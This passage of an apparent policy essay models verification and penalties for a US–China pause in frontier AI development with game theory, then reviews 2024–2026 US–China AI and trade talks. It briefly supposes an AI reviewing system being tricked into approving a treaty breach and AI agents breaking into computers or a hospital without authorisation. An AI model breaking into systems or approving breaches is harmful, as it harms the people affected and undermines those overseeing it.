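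This agrees with Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can work without being perfect, and here the claim holds even in a prisoner's dilemma. But a 32% chance of detection only makes a calculating rival indifferent between pausing and breaking out. If the rival breaks out anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, a government would need monitoring that costs 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. Even at the upper bound, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time.

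The agreement's safety thus depends on how accurately the rival's wants are estimated. If the rival secretly valued a successful breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50% chance of timely detection. That much monitoring would cost slightly more than the 1.5 that either country gains, so no agreement would be possible.

### Why the agreement weakens as compute grows

During Gan's pause, both countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the potential speed of their research every year. The later a follower breaks out, the more computing power it has, while the leader's AI is no further ahead. The follower therefore catches up sooner, so the response window shrinks even while both countries comply.

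| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than accept the cost.

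An inspection standard that is good enough at first can fail later for the same reason. If inspectors had to discover any breakout within ten months, the leader would have two months to spare at the start of the pause, but a follower that broke out in month 12 would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

The date moves when Gan changes the example.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
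|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring. But someone has to check the safety research too, and safety practice is harder to observe than chips. The gain disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. Gan thinks the extra cost could be small if the same inspections cover both chips and safety practice.

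When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The game no longer applies after that, because the follower doesn't have time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

If China closes the gap in chips, the case of equal computing power is the most worrying one for the United States and China. Deterring a follower with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, even if the follower starts six months behind. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement start in this case, but it would not last long.

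### What the dates rest on

Nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for a real treaty. The game also assumes that the danger of a race is 40%, while Gan's simulations of the same scenario put it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

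The dates also rest on the assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the leader's frozen systems. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause overtakes the leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The assumption is therefore reasonable if even a short lead gives a country a military advantage it can use at once, but not if only finishing first matters.

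Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation holds only until month 12.4.

Other assumptions are that every inspection finding is true and public, that a timely finding fully restores the injured country's position, and that a country can't reverse a decision to break out. The game also covers only one review date, so it leaves out the value of a relationship that continues through many reviews, which could make cooperation easier.

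That the window shrinks is more certain than any particular date. It shrinks whenever the follower's research capacity grows while both countries' capabilities stand still, and slowing the whole scenario by half barely changes the result. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development for five years, which is beyond the last date in the table. Under such an agreement, the countries would need to detect violations faster as the pause went on, or resume development sooner.

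An agreement could also limit the growth in computing power. If research capacity stopped growing, the response window would stop shrinking. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. A cap would be fairly easy to check because few companies make the chips. But companies also use these chips to serve customers, so a cap would cost them much more than a pause in research would.

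### When inspection is itself a danger

Gan's cost of monitoring covers only the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that assures a rival of compliance can threaten the security of the country that provides it. Gan mentions this problem but leaves it out of the game. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to sabotage the centre or copy its work. If the access needed to reassure the rival would leave the host too exposed, the two countries may fail to agree even though each would prefer mutual restraint.

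President Putin gave this kind of reason for keeping American nuclear inspectors out in 2023, and Anthropic gave the same kind for its redactions to METR's November report.

In Gan's numbers, monitoring costs 27m, and cooperation is impossible from the start if it costs more than 47m. Security losses from exposure worth three quarters of the inspection bill would therefore be enough to prevent an agreement. Leaks can also shorten the response window, because a follower that learns faster from the leader catches up sooner.

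The traditional remedy is to limit what inspectors can see. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only agreed sensors of an agreed resolution, or could supply the aircraft itself.

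Several recent proposals apply the same idea to AI:

- **Recording traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would tap the network connections of a cluster and record what goes in and out for later checks. The recordings are only raw evidence, and inspectors would still need a way to tell from them whether the owner had complied.
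- **Repeating the work.** Inspectors rerun a declared piece of training to see whether they get the declared result. Cryptographic proofs of training could serve a similar purpose while keeping the details private.
- **Automated review.** An AI system reads a developer's code and experiment logs and reports only possible breaches to human inspectors. Scher warns that inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw the right code, and that nobody had tricked it into approving a breach.

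Rivals could develop such tools together, since a government has more reason to trust a device that its own engineers helped to design. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested nuclear verification methods during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues consider research on AI verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

These tools protect a host's secrets at sites it has declared, but they can't find undeclared data centres. Scher considers finding those the hardest problem, and a government must rely mainly on intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to do it.

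### What the condition should name

A party can make its promise depend on what it fears, such as a rival building a model that can automate AI research, or on a visible substitute, such as a training run above a certain size. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in conditions for relaxing an agreement, where those that are easy to verify are generally less accurate because nobody can unambiguously measure progress in safety research or society's readiness. If an agreement named only those goals, each side would have to judge for itself when they had been reached.

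A condition on capability has the same weakness, because a rival that complies may be unable to prove it and a rival that cheats can dispute the tests. Compliance with a condition on a substitute measure is easier to check, but a rival can meet that condition and still build what the other party fears, for instance by finding better algorithms.

Substitutes for measuring capability directly, such as limits on training compute, also go out of date. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. To hold the rival's capability where it was, the parties would have to cut the limit to an eighth. The lower limit would be harder to enforce, because a secret site with 100,000 H100s could exceed it in about five weeks, compared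 with more than nine months for the original.

When two governments don't trust each other, computing power is usually the better condition for ending the promise, because both can check the large sites and argue about the same numbers. Test results and reports of new algorithms can trigger a milder response, such as an extra inspection or a meeting within 30 days. The parties should also set dates for revising the computing limit before better algorithms make it meaningless. Companies that have the same evaluators inside each of them can also include internal models in the condition.

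Sometimes nothing observable tracks the danger closely enough to stand in for it. The party should then promise only as much restraint as it could accept even if the rival were cheating.

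## Setting the penalty when the evidence may be wrong

Inspectors will miss some breaches of any AI agreement and may report some that never happened. A party that can't get better inspections may hope to compensate with a heavier penalty, such as tariffs on top of a return to racing. How well this works depends on how often inspectors accuse a party that complied.

### A heavier penalty in place of better detection

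In Gan's one-round game, a return to racing is the only punishment, and inspectors never accuse the innocent. The calculation below, which is not in Gan's paper, uses the same payoffs but adds a linked penalty and then false alarms.

Suppose a party found in breach also loses L in another domain, such as trade. L is the total loss over the life of the penalty, in the same units as the payoff table. Take one party under watch, and assume that its rival complies. If the party complies too, it gets C. If it breaches, inspectors find out in time with probability q and it gets R − L. Otherwise it gets T. Complying is at least as good when

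C ≥ q(R − L) + (1 − q)T,

which rearranges to

**q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + L).**

With Gan's payoffs, the required detection probability is 0.7/(2.2 + L), where L is the linked loss. It is 0.32 without a link and 0.13 with a linked loss of 3. At the start of Gan's pause, that loss would cut the cost of enough monitoring from 0.86 to 0.33.

A loss of 3 is severe, since mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 in total. The second domain must be worth at least 3 to the party being monitored, just as the pooled incentive test requires a surplus. That party must also believe the penalty will be imposed. If it sees only a 50% chance that its rival will impose a loss of 3, L is effectively 1.5.

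Unlike a return to racing, a linked penalty can still hurt a violator when the breach is discovered late. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a breach in time to respond. If the penalty follows only a timely finding, L must be at least 1.3. If it follows any finding, and there is a 50% chance that the breach is ever discovered, an L of 0.52 is enough. The lower figure assumes that a party whose breakout succeeded would still care about trade.

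### What false alarms do to the calculation

Now suppose inspectors wrongly find a complying party in breach with probability f. That party also gets R − L, so complying is worth C − f(C − R + L) on average. It is at least as good as cheating when

**q(T − R + L) − f(C − R + L) ≥ T − C.**

A party also has to prefer the agreement to a race without one, so it refuses to join if f exceeds (C − R)/(C − R + L).

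| Linked loss L | Required q, no false alarms | Required q, f = 10% | Highest f the party accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 39% | No limit |
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 43% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | 6% | 15% | 13% |

The condition for complying can also be written as

q − f ≥ (1 − f)(T − C)/(T − R + L).

A larger L shrinks the right-hand side but never makes it zero, so q must exceed f no matter how heavy the penalty is. The threat of losing trade gives a party no reason to comply if it would lose that trade as often by complying as by cheating.

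In practice the limit is tighter, because the party can refuse to join. When f is 10%, it will join only if L is at most 13.5, and a penalty within that limit can deter it only if q is at least 14%.

The calculation covers only a single round and one monitored party, although in a real agreement each side would monitor the other. It assumes that inspections are free, that penalties do no harm to the side imposing them, and that a false finding does as much damage as a true one. It also assumes that the party cares only about its average payoff. A government that gives extra weight to large losses would tolerate fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

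Even a penalty that passes the test may usually fall on the wrong party. Suppose L is 3, q is 22% and f is 10%, and there is a 10% chance that the rival is cheating. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a party found in breach is really guilty is

(0.1 × 0.22) / (0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.022 / 0.112 = 20%.

Better deterrence makes this figure worse. If the threat worked perfectly and nobody ever cheated, every finding would be false.

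### Why the punishment should end

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study the same difficulty in cartels. Cartel members agree to sell less to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand fell. In the model, whenever the price drops below a trigger level, the firms compete for a fixed time as punishment and then go back to restricting output. With the right trigger and length of punishment, no firm cheats, so only a fall in demand ever sets off a price war. The firms still have to carry out the punishment, because if they excused every low price as bad luck, each of them would gain by cheating.

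The same logic gives a length for the punishment in an AI agreement. Suppose two parties review each other's compliance every period. An alarm sends both into a race for n periods, after which restraint resumes. Write a for 1 − δⁿ, which grows from 1 − δ for a punishment of one period to 1 for a permanent one. The agreement is then worth

G = (C − R)/(1 − δ + δfa)

more than permanent racing, and neither party gains by cheating if

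T − C ≤ δ(q − f)aG.

The best punishment is the shortest one that still deters, because a longer punishment means each false alarm destroys more cooperation. With Gan's payoffs, a δ of 0.9, a q of 50% and an f of 10%, one period of racing is too short to deter, but two are enough. Complying parties then get an average of 2.28 per period, compared with 2.10 if the punishment lasts five periods and 1.79 if it is permanent.

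AI fits this model less well than oil or steel does. A cartel that ends a price war can go back to its old prices, but a party that has raced for two years keeps the models it built. A linked penalty, such as a tariff, is easier to undo, because a government that imposed it by mistake can lift it and refund the money.

A refund after a false finding also lowers the required q and raises the highest f that the accused party will accept. Suppose the party's tariff payments go into escrow, and the refund returns three quarters of its loss on average. With L at 3 and f at 10%, the required q falls from 22% to 18%. The highest acceptable f doubles, from 33% to 67%.

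### How one error sets off a feud

Tit-for-tat has no room for error. In the table, both parties use it, and the first advances by mistake in the third round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | restrains | restrains | **advances** | restrains | advances | restrains |
| Second party | restrains | restrains | restrains | advances | restrains | advances |

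From the fourth round on, the parties take turns retaliating, and their average payoff drops from 2.5 to 1.9. A second error can restore cooperation, but it can just as easily leave both racing. In the long run, the parties spend a quarter of the time in each of the four cells of the payoff table, for an average payoff of 1.83. Timmermans (2021) likewise finds in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that even slight noise cuts cooperation from 100% to 50%. A lower error rate only delays the drop.

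Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments and simulations of evolving populations to compare three remedies. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some breaches at random. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back. Pavlov changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. Generosity did very well against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrition did even better against those who had. Pavlov was not robust. One of its weaknesses is that it goes back to restraint every second round against a rival that always advances.

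Grim (1996) describes versions of generous tit-for-tat that forgive one breach in ten or one in three. The table shows how often two such players would cooperate in the long run if each sometimes did the opposite of what it intended.

| Share of breaches forgiven | Cooperation with 1% errors | Cooperation with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% |
| One in ten | 92% | 64% |
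| One in three | 97% | 79% |

Two contrite players would manage about 98% with 1% errors, since each mistake costs one breach and one act of retaliation.

Generosity has a limit, because a rival can exploit it. If a party forgives a share g of breaches, a single breach doesn't pay as long as

T − C ≤ δ(1 − g)(C − S).

In Gan's table, a party can forgive up to 59% of breaches when δ is 0.9 but only 26% when δ is 0.5, so forgiving one in three would be too generous at the lower δ.

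Contrition gives up less than generosity, but it only works if the party that made the mistake knows it did. A company whose engineers accidentally exceeded a training limit can accept the penalty and resume cooperating. But if inspectors wrongly accuse a company, it sees the penalty as an unprovoked attack and retaliates, and its accuser takes the retaliation for a second breach. To handle false alarms, the parties need either some generosity or a way to agree on the facts before anyone retaliates.

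### A graduated response

A drafter can build both into a sequence of steps. The triggers and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Step | What sets it off | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained reading, such as a jump in a site's power use | The other side explains within 14 days | The explanation fits the records |
| Inspection | A missing or poor explanation | Inspectors visit within 30 days | They find no breach |
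| In-kind suspension | Inspectors confirm a breach, or the host keeps them out | The injured side resumes comparable work | The offender stops and proves it |
| Linked penalty | The breach continues 60 days after the finding | A tariff named in advance | It lapses after six months without a new finding |
| Way back | The offender has corrected the breach | Three clean monthly reports | Both sides return to the full terms |

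The first two steps are meant to lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose satellite images and power records raise an alarm in 50% of real breaches and in 20% of cases without one. An inspection then confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. If the inspection's errors are independent of those in the images and records, the detection rate q falls only to 45%, while the false-alarm rate f falls to 2%. With a linked loss of 3, a complying party's expected payoff is 1.60 if the alarm alone triggers the penalty and 2.41 if an inspection must confirm the alarm first.

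How worrying an alarm is depends partly on the rival's record. If a rival with a clean record has a 5% chance of cheating, the alarm above raises it to only 12%. If the chance was 40% to begin with, the alarm raises it to 63%. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) try to tell accidents from intended breaches in the noisy prisoner's dilemma by learning how the other player normally behaves. They treat one departure from a steady pattern as a probable accident unless it happens again. But a party can't wait for a second departure if the first could be decisive, so an alarm about a very large training run should lead straight to an inspection.

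The early steps take time that the injured party may need. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8. During the query and the inspection, the injured party should therefore prepare to restart, which it can do by reserving chips and staff without starting a training run.

In-kind suspension comes before the linked penalty because it is the only step that keeps the offender from pulling ahead. The suspension should also be proportionate to the violation. If inspectors find one forbidden training run, the injured side can conduct one of the same size and keep the rest of the agreement in force. The United States responded similarly when Russia suspended New START.

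Refusing an inspection has to count against the host government, or every cheat would refuse. But a government can have other reasons to keep foreigners out, such as a war, so it should be able to clear itself another way. For instance, it could let in inspectors from a third country, or shut the site down if satellites can confirm the shutdown.

Restoring cooperation should require actions rather than a confession. An innocent party can open a site or supply records, but it can't truthfully admit to a breach, and a government that has publicly denied one will rarely admit to it later. Restoring cooperation should also take some time. In a 1971 experiment by Bixenstine and Gaebelein, a programmed player was slow both to retaliate and to forgive. It retaliated with a 60% chance after the other player's first breach, 80% after the second and 100% after the third, and returned to cooperation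 at the same pace. People cooperated more with this player than with one that copied their moves immediately. Slow retaliation with quick forgiveness worked poorly, because people learned to cheat until they were punished and then restore cooperation with a single cooperative move. Requiring three clean reports instead of one is meant to prevent this.

### Repairing cooperation step by step

A stated way back to cooperation helps only if the offender takes it. If each side thinks the other broke the agreement first, each may wait for the other to act first. In 1962, during the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

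One side announces a small conciliatory step, says the step is meant to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond. It then carries out the step whether or not the other side answers. It takes several such steps over time, in different areas, so that it doesn't become too weak in any one of them. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. If the other side exploits a step, the first side retaliates to about the same extent and then resumes its conciliatory steps. The early steps are unconditional, and later ones depend on reciprocity once the other side has reason to believe in it.

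After an AI agreement breaks down, a government might publish its own computing totals, then invite inspectors to one data centre, then delay one training run by a month. In Gan's table, a party that stops racing completely loses 0.4 if its rival keeps racing and gains 1.5 if its rival stops too. Stopping all at once is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is at least 21%. If the party instead divides its restraint into eight equal steps and abandons the effort after three because the rival hasn't responded, it risks only 0.15, and a 9% chance is enough.

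Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested GRIT on 96 people, half of them women, who each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Because only the middle rounds differed, any difference in how people responded at the end would have to come from them. Lindskold also varied whether people chose before the opponent, after it or at the same time. His experiments on GRIT have generally supported it.

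In another experiment, the opponent responded to people's penalties with equal, heavier or lighter ones, then began making honest promises to cooperate. People who had received equal penalties cooperated more at first than the others, but the effect faded, probably because the opponent never retaliated when people exploited its promises. Other experiments found that people respond better to a conciliatory step when the other side explains it as an attempt to bring about cooperation, when it requires a sacrifice, and when it comes from the stronger side, whose generosity looks less like weakness. This suggests that the leader in AI is better placed than the follower to make the first conciliatory move.

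All this evidence comes from people playing for low stakes. Historical cases, such as Kennedy's announcement on nuclear tests in 1963 and Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977, involved much higher stakes but had several causes. Both also came after a frightening crisis or a costly war, when the other side had its own reasons to want a way out. Reciprocity does poorly in experiments with people who mainly want to beat the other player, because they have little interest in mutual cooperation. If a government aims to dominate AI, a rival's small concessions are unlikely to change its mind, but the rival will learn of the problem without giving up much.

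### Signs of a badly set penalty

A penalty may be working even if nobody has ever used it, but a confirmed breach that passes without a response is a bad sign. Often the reason is that the penalty is too large for the breach, as when the only sanction for a late report is to end all trade. A smaller first step would solve that problem. A complete absence of alarms is also suspicious. If inspectors raise a false alarm in 10% of reviews, there is only a 12% chance of getting through 20 reviews without one. A run that long without an alarm may mean that the inspectors aren't looking or that someone is suppressing what they find.

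The opposite fault is to impose a penalty based on a rumour. Leaked intelligence or a competitor's complaint can justify a query, but a government that goes straight to tariffs raises f for every party that complies. One test is to calculate the share of past penalties that later inspections supported. If it is low, the rival has probably noticed and may conclude that complying won't protect it.

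Some penalties also stay in force long after the breach has ended. Congress kept Russia under the Jackson–Vanik amendment until 2012, about two decades after Moscow had stopped restricting emigration. A rival that expects this has little reason to correct a breach. A linked penalty should therefore expire on a fixed date unless inspectors report a new breach, so that the government has to make a new decision only if it wants to keep the penalty.

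## Applying the steps to the US–China talks on AI

The United States and China have discussed AI safety on and off since 2024, while fighting over advanced chips, tariffs and rare earths (metals needed for magnets and electronics). The two governments have published no conditions for their AI talks. But the talks have stalled, resumed and moved into the trade negotiations as the wider relationship changed, so an outsider can't easily tell whether either side would end them over chips.

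### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. None of them is reported as saying that China offered safety measures in return for looser controls. The Americans heard China's objection to the controls but left without knowing whether it would adopt safety measures if the controls were loosened.

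In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, says they agreed that a human rather than AI should make this decision. Under the agreement, an AI system could still interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, so it is narrower than the Los Angeles Times' description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

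Neither government made a concession on another issue in exchange for the Lima statement. Four months before it, China had halted nuclear arms talks over Taiwan. A month after the statement, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls. China was willing to link issues that autumn, but it did not go back on the statement in response to the chip controls.

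Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. The two governments then held no official talks on AI until 2026.

### What each side suspended in the trade truce

In the 2025 trade war, Chinese controls on rare earths helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea that autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists each side's steps separately, and the table below matches them by subject.

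| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and kept higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 |
| Technology and minerals | Suspended a rule extending export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended its October 2025 controls on rare earths and promised general export licences for several minerals |
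| Shipping | Suspended measures against Chinese shipbuilding | Withdrew its countermeasures |
| Purchases | None | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 |

The fact sheet doesn't specify which step was taken in return for which, or what one government may do if the other falls short of its commitments. It is reasonable to infer that the pause on rare-earth controls was given in return for the pause on the affiliates rule.

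Most of the steps are suspensions, so each government keeps a penalty that it can impose at short notice. A government's old measures also return if it does nothing before the truce's deadline, whereas a rival could meet the condition of Kennedy's 1963 promise on nuclear tests by doing nothing.

Reports differ on when the truce expires, partly because it began with several deadlines. The American suspensions ran until 10 November 2026, so China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), written in May, gives November as the end of the truce. China's pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ran until 27 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments extended the truce in September to 10 January 2027. On 24 November China moved the minerals deadline to the same date. A drafter can avoid this confusion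 by listing every suspended measure with its expiry date.

China's compliance has been uneven. By late November, it was close to meeting its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a limited part of its other promised farm purchases, according to Emarat Al Youm's *قمة الصين.. ترامب يستمتع بالأضواء وشي يعزز مكانته الدولية* (2026). Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Anyone with customs records can check a promise of 25 million tonnes. But in September the White House said only that it wanted rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", which gives neither side a way to show that China has done enough.

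### AI joins the trade talks

AI returned to the agenda in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments, and that the two had quietly discussed an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that summit covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but does not mention AI, so Washington at least did not present the dialogue as part of the trade deal.

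The two countries held their first round of AI talks in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry said the talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

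Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and formally established the dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also endorsed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Chinese list of outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), presents AI and trade separately and doesn't make either depend on the other.

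The same officials bargain over tariffs and run the AI talks, which links the two even though that link is not in the list. They can easily offer a concession in one for progress in the other. If the trade mechanism broke down, the AI dialogue would also lose its organisers.

### Two accounts of what the leaders agreed

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
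| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | Which systems the talks cover |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident |
| Human control, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control | Whether China made a military commitment |

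The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He uses it for AI in general, not only for the systems far beyond human ability that Katzke and Futerman have in mind. The difference is harmless in a conversation about risks, but in a binding text, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not super intelligence.

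The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more seriously. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave narrower versions covering only "major" military actions or the launch of a major operation. He did not say what makes an action major, or whether a soldier who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved".

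Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese version from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This proposal is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. The two leaders may well have agreed on more in private. But until both governments publish the same sentence, an American official who accused China of breaking the agreement would be relying on a television interview. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had endorsed it.

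### What the incident channel would have to report

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents belong in the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a database but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

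The lower threshold is better for building trust, because it lets each government report an accident before the other discovers it. Suppose an agent from one country breaks into a hospital in the other, and the victim's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. When it complains, the other government says the attack was an accident. If an innocent government would say this 90% of the time and a guilty one 80%, the chance of a deliberate attack falls only to 28%. Suppose instead that the other government reports the agent before anyone complains. If innocent governments do this half the time and guilty ones 5% of the time, the chance falls to 4%.

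Governments can report incidents early only if they know about them, so Triolo says both would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The trigger should be the unauthorised access itself, whatever the motive. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber-espionage applied only if the thief intended to help companies compete. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

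A channel can also go unused. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Staff who exchange minor reports every month would at least know whom to call in an emergency.

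### The chip rule and China's response

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of news reports. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The rule's effect will depend on how strictly Washington enforces it.

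Trump reportedly put off tougher limits. When asked that day about disagreements in his administration over China, he said he did not think you would want to insult the country just before arriving there. Bessent later said that the H200, Nvidia's second-best class of AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Xi did not repeat the threat in public, and as of 21 November the two governments still planned to hold their next AI dialogue on the 27th. China's pause on its minerals ban was also due to expire on the 27th, but Beijing extended it on the 24th. Officials also held the first farm talks under the new Board of Trade on 23 and 24 November (News, *China,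 US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

Beijing has milder options than ending the truce. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κίνα* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, mentions penalties for particular American technology companies and stricter licensing of minerals for defence uses. It warns that broad new mineral controls could provoke Trump and strengthen Washington's hardliners.

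On 30 November China announced export controls on some walking robots and their components, effective from 29 December. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products are expected to follow.

### Which links are stated and which are inferred

China's threat over the chip rule is a stated link, although China didn't specify the penalty. China also openly retaliated for chip controls with its minerals ban of December 2024. Bessent denied another link, saying that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

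Trump's delay of tougher chip limits is a borderline case. His remark suggests he wanted a good atmosphere for the summit, but there is no report of a Chinese promise in return. Without such a promise, the delay is a courtesy, and Beijing can't know what it would have to do to keep the delay in place.

Some observers linked the minerals extension to Trump's support for Jensen Huang, who had resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal and favours selling advanced chips to China. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was maintaining the truce and keeping the AI dispute from spreading, but that the dispute could still escalate if the next American chip measure went further.

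The robot controls came two weeks after the chip rule, which makes retaliation plausible. But timing alone is weak evidence, because governments prepare export controls for many reasons. A government that wants its rival to change course should say which action it is responding to. Otherwise the rival may not learn what would end the penalty.

The claim that the AI dialogue would end if the truce did is also an inference. The danger is real, because China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The chip rule was a milder test, and plans for the dialogue survived the rule's first few days.

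### What to offer China, if anything

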